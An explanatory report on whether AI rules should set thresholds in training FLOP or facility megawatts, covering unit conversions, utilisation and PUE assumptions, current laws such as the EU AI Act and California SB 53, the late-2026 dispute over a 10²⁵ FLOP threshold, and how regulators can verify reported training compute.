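# Facility power or training FLOP: which unit should AI rules use?

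## What do FLOP and megawatts measure, and how does one convert into the other?

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee artificial intelligence through the computing it needs. Building a leading AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, which run on specialised chips, and the largest sites full of these chips draw as much electricity as a city. A regulator can therefore set a threshold for either the calculations or the electricity. Most rules that single out powerful models set it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, and a developer who crosses it takes on extra duties. A threshold in megawatts would instead single out computing sites by the electrical power they draw.

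Neither FLOP nor megawatts measure danger directly. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide mechanism for halting large training runs. They call compute thresholds a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk" and favour them because a regulator can apply them before a dangerous model exists, while tests of a model's abilities can miss failures that nobody thought to test for.

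A model is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the first stage, software feeds the model large amounts of text or other data, checks how well it predicts that data, and adjusts the parameters to improve the next prediction. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model tries tasks and the software adjusts it according to how well it did. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, for a customer or for the developer. RL and inference overlap, because an RL run uses inference to generate the attempts it scores.

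### FLOP, FLOP/s, watts and watt-hours

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. A total of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred trillion trillion operations. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. *Estimation*, the guide that the research organisation Epoch AI follows in compiling its public database of AI models, counts such a step as two FLOP. It also counts an operation on low-precision numbers the same as an operation on more precise ones.

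For language models, a short formula gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data × passes through the data

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Applying a parameter to a token takes two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with a trillion parameters on one pass through about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes just over 10²⁶ FLOP. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula counts only the active parameters.

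FLOP/s measures computing speed in floating-point operations per second. The usual reference chip is NVIDIA's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Analysts often express the combined capacity of different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI defines one H100e as the peak performance of a single H100.

Electricity is also measured as both a rate and an amount. A watt is a rate of one joule per second. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts and a megawatt (MW) is a million. The average American household draws about 1.2 kW (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*), so a 100 MW site uses about as much as 80,000 homes. A watt-hour is an amount, equal to one watt for one hour, or 3,600 joules. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy that chips used to generate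 answers from a large set of models. An ordinary chat reply took 184 joules on average, about 0.05 watt-hours. An answer to a harder problem, which the model first reasoned through at length, took 4,625 joules, or 1.3 watt-hours.

| | Arithmetic | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | FLOP | megawatt-hours (MWh) |
| Rate | FLOP/s | megawatts (MW) |

Training FLOP is a total amount of arithmetic, while facility power is a rate of electricity use. Converting one into the other requires relating arithmetic to electricity and also knowing how long the computation runs, which neither number includes.

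A FLOP total covers all the work done on one model, wherever and whenever it happened, while a power figure describes a place. Epoch AI, which estimates the size of 96 large AI data centres from satellite images and permits, treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network joins them. One such site can run experiments, train several models and answer customers' questions on the same day. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *Methodology* for these estimates that outsiders often do not know which AI company is renting which part of a site.

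A limit on the rate of computation doesn't limit the total, because a job can run longer. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two figures that regulatory proposals often cite, 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster of chips and 10²⁵ FLOP for a model. A cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, running at 35% of that peak, would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three days and 10²⁷ FLOP in about eleven months.

In practice, developers have a reason not to run one training job forever. Chips, training methods and budgets all improve, so past a certain length a run will finish after one that started later. Parshall estimates the longest run worth starting with a standard formula, which is one divided by the combined yearly growth rate of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If a strict treaty slowed all three, the limit would be about two years. In that time, Parshall estimates,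 some 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW could complete 10²⁷ FLOP. This estimate is deliberately generous to the developer, since it implies chips working at nearly 80% of their peak speed day and night. At a more ordinary 35%, the same job needs about 45,000 chips and 72 MW. Even 72 MW is a modest site by present standards, so a long run can reach a very large FLOP total without a large site.

### From megawatts to FLOP

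The conversion follows the electricity from the site's meter to the arithmetic. Part of it never reaches a computer, because cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment take a share. Engineers express that overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, a site needs 1.2 MW for every 1 MW of computing. The servers that receive the power can perform some maximum number of FLOP/s per watt, which depends on the chips inside them. Real jobs then achieve only part of that maximum, and the part they achieve is the utilisation. Multiplying by the running time gives the total:

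FLOP = (site power ÷ PUE) × peak FLOP/s per watt of server power × utilisation × seconds

Take a 100 MW site full of H100 servers, with a PUE of 1.2 and a utilisation of 0.35.

1. Dividing 100 MW by 1.2 leaves 83.3 MW for the servers.
2. A standard H100 server holds eight chips and draws at most 10.2 kW, according to NVIDIA. The site therefore has room for about 8,200 servers, or 65,000 chips.
3. Eight chips at 989 trillion FLOP/s make 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per server, which is about 0.78 trillion FLOP/s per watt. The whole site peaks at 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
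4. At 35% utilisation it achieves 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
5. Dividing 10²⁶ by that speed gives 4.4 million seconds, or 51 days.

A 100 MW site that takes 51 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP consumes about 123,000 MWh. A 10 MW site would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, since both the power and the FLOP are ten times smaller.

The formula starts from the power of the whole server because the chips draw only part of it. Eight H100s account for 5.6 kW of the 10.2 kW, and processors, memory, fans and networking use the rest. For a newer NVIDIA design, Epoch AI estimates that servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their AI chips at peak, that switches and management computers add 14% to this, and that a peak PUE of 1.4 then brings the facility to 2.44 times the power of the chips. The worked example leaves out the switches, and adding the same 14% would raise its result from 51 days to 58.

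Parshall puts one of NVIDIA's newer liquid-cooled servers, the GB200 NVL4, at about 0.66 kW per H100e, roughly half of what H100 servers need. With these servers, the same 83 MW supports twice the speed, and the site reaches the same 10²⁶ FLOP in 26 days on about 61,000 MWh. The computing speed a megawatt supports therefore changes with every generation of chips.

The halving comes from specification sheets, and measured savings vary. Chung and colleagues compared H100 chips with the newer B200 on inference, holding both to the same response speed. For language models, the B200 used a median of 35% less energy, but individual cases ranged from 82% less to 53% more. The H100 used less energy mainly when answers had to come quickly, because several H100s in parallel could meet the deadline more efficiently than fewer B200s.

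### How far the answer moves

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the worked example and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Days for a 100 MW site to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| None (H100, PUE 1.2, utilisation 0.35) | 51 |
| Utilisation 0.50 | 36 |
| Utilisation 0.21 | 85 |
| PUE 1.09 | 46 |
| PUE 1.58 | 67 |
| Chip with half the power per H100e | 26 |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack | 32 |
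| NVIDIA Vera Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic | 21 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 74 |

Utilisation is the least visible of these inputs. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is tokens processed per second times the FLOP required per token, divided by the hardware's peak FLOP/s. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large training runs. Meta reported 38–43% for its Llama 3.1 model on H100s, a range that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) adopts in its estimates. The pretraining run in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reached only 21% when running steadily, and 18% when the average included the slow warm-up after each restart.

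Most of the loss comes from waiting, because a large model has to be spread over many chips, which must exchange results before any can continue. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this communication overhead at 10–15% with only 64 chips. Splitting the model into consecutive segments, each on its own chips, adds idle time at the start and end of every batch, which is another 15–25% in the book's four-segment example. Its rule of thumb for engineers is to aim for more than 40% utilization, but that target is a poor estimate for an unknown run.

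Which operations count in the numerator is partly a matter of convention. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed, but the usual formula leaves out the repeated operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a model trained on 256 NVIDIA GB200 chips whose utilisation was 26% excluding the repeated work and 33% including it. A developer could honestly report either of two FLOP totals for that run, one more than a quarter higher than the other.

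RL widens the gap. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster RL for AI agents, reports utilisation only for the chips that update the model. The figure counts the time those chips spend waiting for the model's attempts, but leaves out the chips that generate the attempts and the FLOP they perform. Using it in the site formula would be a mistake, because the site's metered power includes the generating chips.

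Power use doesn't always track useful arithmetic within a single chip, either. Enskat and Wiesner ran almost 3,000 training tests on six kinds of chip, one chip at a time. When the chip was busy with arithmetic, as in production training, power rose linearly with utilisation. When they fed it one example at a time, utilisation fell below 1.3%, but power stayed at about 60% of its level with 128 examples. A chip that spends its time moving data does very little useful arithmetic but still draws much of its usual power.

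PUE affects the result less. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, while the industry average for 2023 was 1.58, an Uptime Institute figure that *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) uses. The difference between those two values changes the result of the worked example by 21 days. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the sites it tracks at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for those elsewhere, unless it has better evidence, so 1.2 is a fair but slightly favourable choice.

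Chip type matters more. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, draws 559 kW, against 145 kW for an NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the power per trillion FLOP/s as 1.87 watts for Huawei's system and 0.81 for NVIDIA's, a ratio of 2.3. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the ratio at 2.6. An H100 server draws about 1.3 watts per trillion FLOP/s. A megawatt limit would therefore allow less than half as much arithmetic on a site of Ascend chips as on a site of GB200s. The real difference is probably larger, since Epoch AI judges that Huawei's less mature software keeps its chips further below their peak. Huawei's 2026 generation has not obviously caught up in efficiency. Its Atlas 350 card draws 600 watts and delivers 1.56 PFLOP/s (a PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion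 FLOP/s) on 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware. If its 8-bit speed is half that, as Epoch AI reports for the same chip family, the card needs about twice the power of an H100 for the same 8-bit arithmetic.

The spread also appears between American sites. The Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has the largest power capacity for computing of any that Epoch AI tracks, at 1,037 MW, and holds the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW and holds the equivalent of 1,019,000. Abilene has 57% more computing capacity per megawatt, so ranking the two sites by power reverses their order by speed.

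The conversion also depends on number format. Chips run faster on lower-precision numbers, and the gain is large on the latest designs. NVIDIA says a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 of its new Rubin chips. Their combined peak is 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 7 × 10²⁰ on 8-bit numbers. The table's 21 days uses the 16-bit figure, with no separate PUE because NVIDIA's 100 MW covers the whole site. On 8-bit numbers the same site would need about five days, if the job could sustain 35% of the higher peak. Epoch AI believes most frontier training already uses 8-bit numbers and defines its H100e at that precision, whereas Parshall defines it at 16 bits. One Rubin chip is therefore worth about four H100s on Parshall's definition and nearly nine on Epoch AI's.

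A utilisation figure is meaningful only alongside the peak it was measured against. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) scores its 4-bit training against the chip's 16-bit peak, so its figure measures effective speed, not how busy the 4-bit circuits were. The peak on a specification sheet may also be the wrong one for training. NVIDIA's sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, twice the figure used here, because NVIDIA normally quotes a mode that skips zeros in the data and rarely applies to training. Using the larger number in the formula would give 26 days instead of 51.

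Depending on the combination of assumptions, a 100 MW site would take from about two weeks to more than five months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The shorter time assumes Rubin chips running at 50% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, and the longer time assumes Huawei's system at 21% utilisation in a building with a PUE of 1.58.

### Four meanings of "100 MW"

The formula also doesn't specify which measure of power to use, and even one H100 server has several. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data. The server drew 1.8 kW when idle. While training a mid-sized language model, it averaged 7.8 kW and peaked at 8.4 kW, about the same as in a stress test designed to push every chip to its limit. NVIDIA rates the server at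 10.2 kW. Its six power supplies total 19.8 kW because two are spares and the others have extra capacity.

The same distinctions apply to a whole site. Sustained power is the average over weeks or months. Peak draw is the highest level the site reaches. Rated capacity is what the site's equipment could draw if all of it ran at full power. The contracted grid connection is the most power the utility has agreed to deliver. Utilities enforce this limit, and Parshall describes one in Washington State that fined or disconnected cryptocurrency miners who exceeded their rated service. A connection can be larger than a site needs today if its owner plans more buildings, or smaller if the site has its own generators, such as the gas turbines at Abilene.

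These figures differ enough to change what a limit permits. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Parshall expresses the same relation as a load factor, which is average load divided by peak demand, and puts it at about 0.5 for a typical business that closes at night. A cluster training around the clock has a load factor much closer to 1. Cooling needs more power on hot days, so a site's PUE at peak is somewhat higher than its average over the year.

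The worked example used the server's rated power of 10.2 kW. Newkirk and colleagues found that even the heaviest jobs averaged no more than 76% of that rating, and that estimates of training energy based on it were off by 27–37%. If 100 MW is instead the site's sustained draw and servers average 76% of their rating, the site can run nearly a third more servers, and the time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP falls from 51 days to 39. The choice between rated and sustained power also affects which sites a rule would cover. A data centre built for 100 MW that averages 70 MW over the year would exceed an 80 MW threshold if the rule used rated capacity, but not if it used sustained power.

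## Which rules use each unit today?

The European Union and three American states have laws governing the most capable AI models, and all of these laws use training FLOP to identify those models. Governments also use megawatts to identify data centres, but mostly to manage electricity grids, water and household bills. US policy also included a threshold based on a site's computing speed for just under fifteen months, until January 2025.

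| Rule | Line | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Model risk | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties from $500 million in revenue | Model risk | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Model risk | Enacted, starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Model risk | Enacted |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP per model, 10²⁰ FLOP/s per cluster | Model risk | Revoked January 2025 |
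| MIRI draft treaty | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Model risk | Proposal |
| EU data centre reporting | 500 kW of computing equipment | Energy efficiency | In force |
| Texas SB 6 | 75 MW | Grid reliability and cost | In force |
| Australian data centre standards | 30 MW and 100 MW | Energy, water, local impact | Proposal |

### Laws that count training FLOP

The lowest FLOP threshold in force is in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, have testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who neglect them. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should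 Too*, an August 2026 survey from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, explains that a developer can still rebut the presumption by showing the Commission that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

The American threshold is ten times higher and dates from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government and describe how they secured the model and managed its risks. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

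No released model crossed the main threshold in Biden's order, 10²⁶ FLOP, while the order was in force. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first to cross it was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. xAI may still have had to report Grok 3 during training, because the order covered training as well as release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps a training-compute threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report safety incidents, and may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. The strictest duties, chiefly publishing and following a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers with at least $500 million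 in yearly revenue. A small company that trained a model above the threshold would therefore have light duties, and a very large company whose models all stayed below it would have none.

As first passed, New York's RAISE Act combined a similar FLOP threshold with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, and also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost minimum and the coverage of distilled models with California's language. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has adopted the same definition in SB 315, and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House, also uses it.

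The laws differ more in how their thresholds can change. The Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, without new legislation, and the AI Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The EU's guidance also counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, which SB 53 does not mention.

A draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025 sets a far lower threshold. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes the treaty's terms. The treaty, which remains a proposal, would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) above 10²³. Developers could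 still train models between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but under monitoring. The EU and California allow large models but attach duties to them, while the treaty's ban would start at a tenth of the level where the EU's duties begin.

### The line on computing speed

Executive Order 14110 had a second line, and this one applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. The order defined such a cluster by three conditions:

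- the machines sat together in a single data centre;
- networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them;
- their theoretical maximum speed for training AI was at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

The third condition refers to peak speed, regardless of how heavily or how long a cluster is used, so owners had to report clusters that had never trained anything. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version that kept the 10²⁰ threshold and raised the networking figure to 300 gigabits per second, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

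A site at exactly this threshold, running at 35% utilisation, would take about 33 days to reach the order's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for models. The two thresholds therefore fitted together reasonably well, because a cluster exempt from reporting would have needed at least a month to train a model that had to be reported.

Converting the cluster line into megawatts takes four steps. For H100s:

1. Dividing 10²⁰ by the chip's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s gives about 101,000 chips.
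2. At eight chips per server, that makes about 12,600 servers.
3. At 10.2 kW each, the servers draw 129 MW.
4. A PUE of 1.2 brings the whole site to about 155 MW.

The A100, from NVIDIA's previous generation, has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and an eight-chip A100 server draws at most 6.5 kW. Reaching the same threshold takes about 320,000 A100s in 40,000 servers, which draw 260 MW, or about 310 MW with cooling and other overheads. An owner with A100s could therefore run a site that draws twice as much power before having to report it. The next table extends the comparison to the other systems in the previous section.

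| Hardware | Site power at 10²⁰ FLOP/s (16-bit) |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 servers | about 310 MW |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | about 225 MW |
| NVIDIA H100 servers | about 155 MW |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | about 97 MW |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin | about 63 MW |

The order also counted "integer or floating-point operations" without saying how precise the numbers had to be. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so if 8-bit operations counted, the H100 site would cross the threshold at about 77 MW, and a Rubin site at about 14 MW. A site of A100s running at 16 bits would need more than twenty times as much power to reach the threshold as a site of Rubin chips running at 8 bits.

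A megawatt threshold likewise covers sites with different computing speeds. A rule at 100 MW would cover A100 sites with a peak speed of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and Rubin sites with 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about five times as much. Both conversions are correct. A regulator who cares about computing but writes the rule in megawatts accepts a spread of about that size, as does one who cares about electricity but writes the rule in FLOP/s.

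The MIRI draft treaty would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and draw about 24 kW with overheads, as much as 20 American homes. This registration threshold is some 6,000 times lower than the one in Biden's order, while the treaty's ban on models starts only a hundred times below the order's reporting threshold for models. Running alone at 35% utilisation, 16 H100s would need three weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where the treaty's monitoring begins, and nearly six years to reach its ban.

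### Rules that count megawatts

Governments have many more rules about data centres' electricity use than about the models inside them. Most of the electricity rules predate serious political interest in AI risk or have nothing to do with it.

The European Union's reporting rule has the lowest power threshold. The Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation under it require operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and share of renewable power to a European database every year. The aim is to compare sites and push them to waste less. The threshold applies to the installed power demand of the computing equipment and excludes cooling, so at a PUE of 1.2 a site just over it could draw 600 kW in total. About 390 H100s fit under 500 kW, and they would take more than two years to reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold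 for models. The database ought therefore to include practically every European site that matters for frontier training, along with many that don't.

American states have written their rules around requests for large new grid connections:

- Texas passed SB 6 in 2025. It sets connection standards for new customers that ask for 75 MW or more at one site, makes them pay for the studies their requests require, and lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency.
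- Oregon passed a law the same year that puts users able to draw more than 20 MW into their own price class, so that households don't pay for the power lines and plants that data centres need.
- In Ohio, regulators approved a tariff for the utility AEP under which new data centres above 25 MW pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to twelve years, whether or not they use it.

All three address the risk that a utility builds expensive equipment for a customer who never arrives or leaves early, and others have to pay for it. A cryptocurrency mine or an aluminium smelter can cause the same problem as an AI developer, and the Texas and Oregon laws are not limited to AI sites.

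A 2026 bill in Congress would go further than any of these by putting a moratorium on new AI data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders, its best-known backer, has argued that a pause would give democracy time to catch up with the technology, a motive much closer to AI policy than to grid planning. But a moratorium stops construction without imposing any continuing duties on the sites already running.

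Australia's proposal comes closest to combining the two subjects. *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* (Mills, 2026) summarises the three tiers set out in a government consultation in September 2026. Sites below 30 MW would be exempt, and those between 30 and 100 MW would have to meet basic requirements on energy and water. Operators with a site above 100 MW, or with more than 150 MW across all their sites, would face heavier obligations, including consulting local communities and developing the workforce. An operator with four 40 MW sites would therefore fall into the top tier, because its sites total 160 MW. Submissions closed on 9 October, and the government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027.

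The stated purposes are certainty for investors and control of environmental and community effects. But the same proposal raises the possibility of minimum security and safety expectations for frontier AI training in Australia, including a duty to tell the authorities about AI incidents. If the final law tied that duty to the megawatt tiers, Australia would have a power threshold for AI safety. Mills doesn't describe such a link, and a government might have reason to avoid one. A 30 MW site using H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 17 days, so an exemption below 30 MW would leave out sites that can train a model the EU presumes to be risky.

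None of the safety laws and proposals described above sets its threshold in megawatts. When their supporters mention electricity, it is usually as a way to find sites. Rahman, for instance, assumes that regulators can track the biggest data centres through the power grid and satellite images, but the legal limits he analyses are in FLOP and H100-equivalents. A rule that used facility power to trigger AI safety duties would therefore have little legal precedent, and its drafters would have to choose among several definitions of a megawatt. The EU counts the power of installed computing equipment, Oregon counts the power a customer is able to draw, and Texas counts the power a customer asks the grid to deliver. None of the three uses sustained power.

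### The dispute over 10²⁵

In the United States, the debate in late 2026 has been about where to set the FLOP threshold. In June, Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, published an Advanced AI Framework that would apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ training FLOP, which is the same threshold as Europe's and a tenth of California's. To be covered, a developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

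Developers who met both conditions would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would also have to publish the results, report on their overall risk at least every six months, and bring in an independent evaluator. Anthropic concedes that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria every year.

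In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked to Politico. It would allow the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

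David Sacks, an investor and formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected the next day. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He returned to the point on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones, so a low threshold would protect the companies already in the lead. The same article puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

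Amodei had already answered the general charge in August, when Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules only it could easily follow. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei replied that his company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and help smaller competitors, and that he pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs and how advanced a model is.

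Sacks's objection would be largely right if the FLOP line were the only test, because a 10 MW site can cross 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two months, and every new generation of chips makes that cheaper. But the June framework also had dollar tests, which would exempt a startup with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget however many FLOP it used. If the October bill kept those tests, as the spokesperson's description implies, the firms it covered would be large by most standards.

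His word "eventually" is still partly right. The revenue threshold rises only with inflation, while AI revenues have been growing much faster, so more companies would pass both tests each year, including some selling models well behind the frontier. Anthropic's yearly review could raise the thresholds, but the framework doesn't require it.

Safety advocates attacked the bill from the other side, and their complaints had little to do with FLOP. The two main ones, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), were that evaluators would certify themselves, without standards or licences, and that the government would find it harder to block a model than under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that would override some state AI laws, but that promise doesn't cover the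 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

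## Can a regulator measure each one?

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether a model or site exceeds it. For training FLOP, that is usually the developer, because computation leaves little evidence outside the building. Electricity use shows up in bills, permits and cooling equipment, and in one well-known case it showed up in the exhaust of gas turbines.

### Two ways to calculate training FLOP

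A developer can work out training FLOP from the model's design, using the formula of six times parameters times training tokens. It can also start from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Suppose a developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and the model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters on every token.

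1. From the design, 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ gives 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. From the hardware, the developer's logs show 1,000 H100s running for 18 days at 40% utilisation. Eighteen days is 1.56 million seconds, and 1,000 × 1.56 × 10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 gives 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The two answers are about 3% apart. An outsider might know the chips and the dates but would have to guess the utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives a usual range of 20–60%, which puts the hardware answer anywhere from 3.1 × 10²³ to 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, published this outside study without adopting its views.

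The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives a cruder shortcut in its brief *Measuring Training Compute*. It multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak speed and leaves out utilisation. In the example, this gives 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two and a half times too high. An overestimate like this can still safely show that a model is below a threshold.

The design formula makes a smaller error by leaving out the work of relating each token to the others in the same passage, which grows with the passage's length. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. For that model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. These figures are consistent with Meta's hardware, since its 16,384 H100s would need about 68 days at 40% utilisation to perform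 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and large training runs usually last two to four months.

Other pairs of estimates agree less closely. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both calculations, in which the two results typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. They also cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two. Counting conventions alone can produce a twofold gap. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some counting tools treat a combined multiplication and addition as one FLOP, while chip makers' peak speeds treat it as two.

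Close agreement between the two calculations can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The usual utilisation figure already depends on the design formula's FLOP per token, so the hardware calculation will match the formula's result whether or not the token count is right. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' activity logs.

### Records, margins and checks

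The developer holds nearly all the data either calculation needs. Developers rarely publish these figures, but computing is expensive enough that any large developer will keep careful accounts. A cloud company that rents out chips also has billing records showing how many chips a customer had and for how long. These records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work.

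The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate training FLOP by either method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. Developers must document their assumptions and give the total to two significant figures in any notification. All operations count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers.

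With a 30% margin, a developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within the rules, when the true total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter about simplifying the formula and accepts only shortcuts that together change the total by less than 5%. Its brief and the European Commission both leave out calculations that a chip repeats only to save memory, so for a run like the earlier GB200 example, a developer should report the total without them. A total taken from chip activity logs may need correcting downwards because it includes the repeated work.

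The Forum generally prefers the design formula because it is more precise. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique, and reveals less about a model's design. They would accept averages for a whole cluster, since at 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every half hour and logs for individual chips would be unmanageable. The hardware method's main weakness is that it can't separate two jobs sharing a chip, which matters if a rule counts only one of them.

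They still want developers to report both estimates, and suggest using the harmonic mean of the two as the official total, which is closer to the smaller number than the ordinary average is. If a developer reported 7 × 10²⁴ from one method and 1.4 × 10²⁵ from the other, the ordinary average would be 1.05 × 10²⁵, over the EU's threshold, but the harmonic mean would be 9.3 × 10²⁴, under it.

They also compare the two estimates as a first check on the developer's honesty. They would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a breach, which is a generous allowance, since California's threshold is ten times the EU's. They concede that a regulator can't detect fraud with certainty by comparing numbers that all come from the developer.

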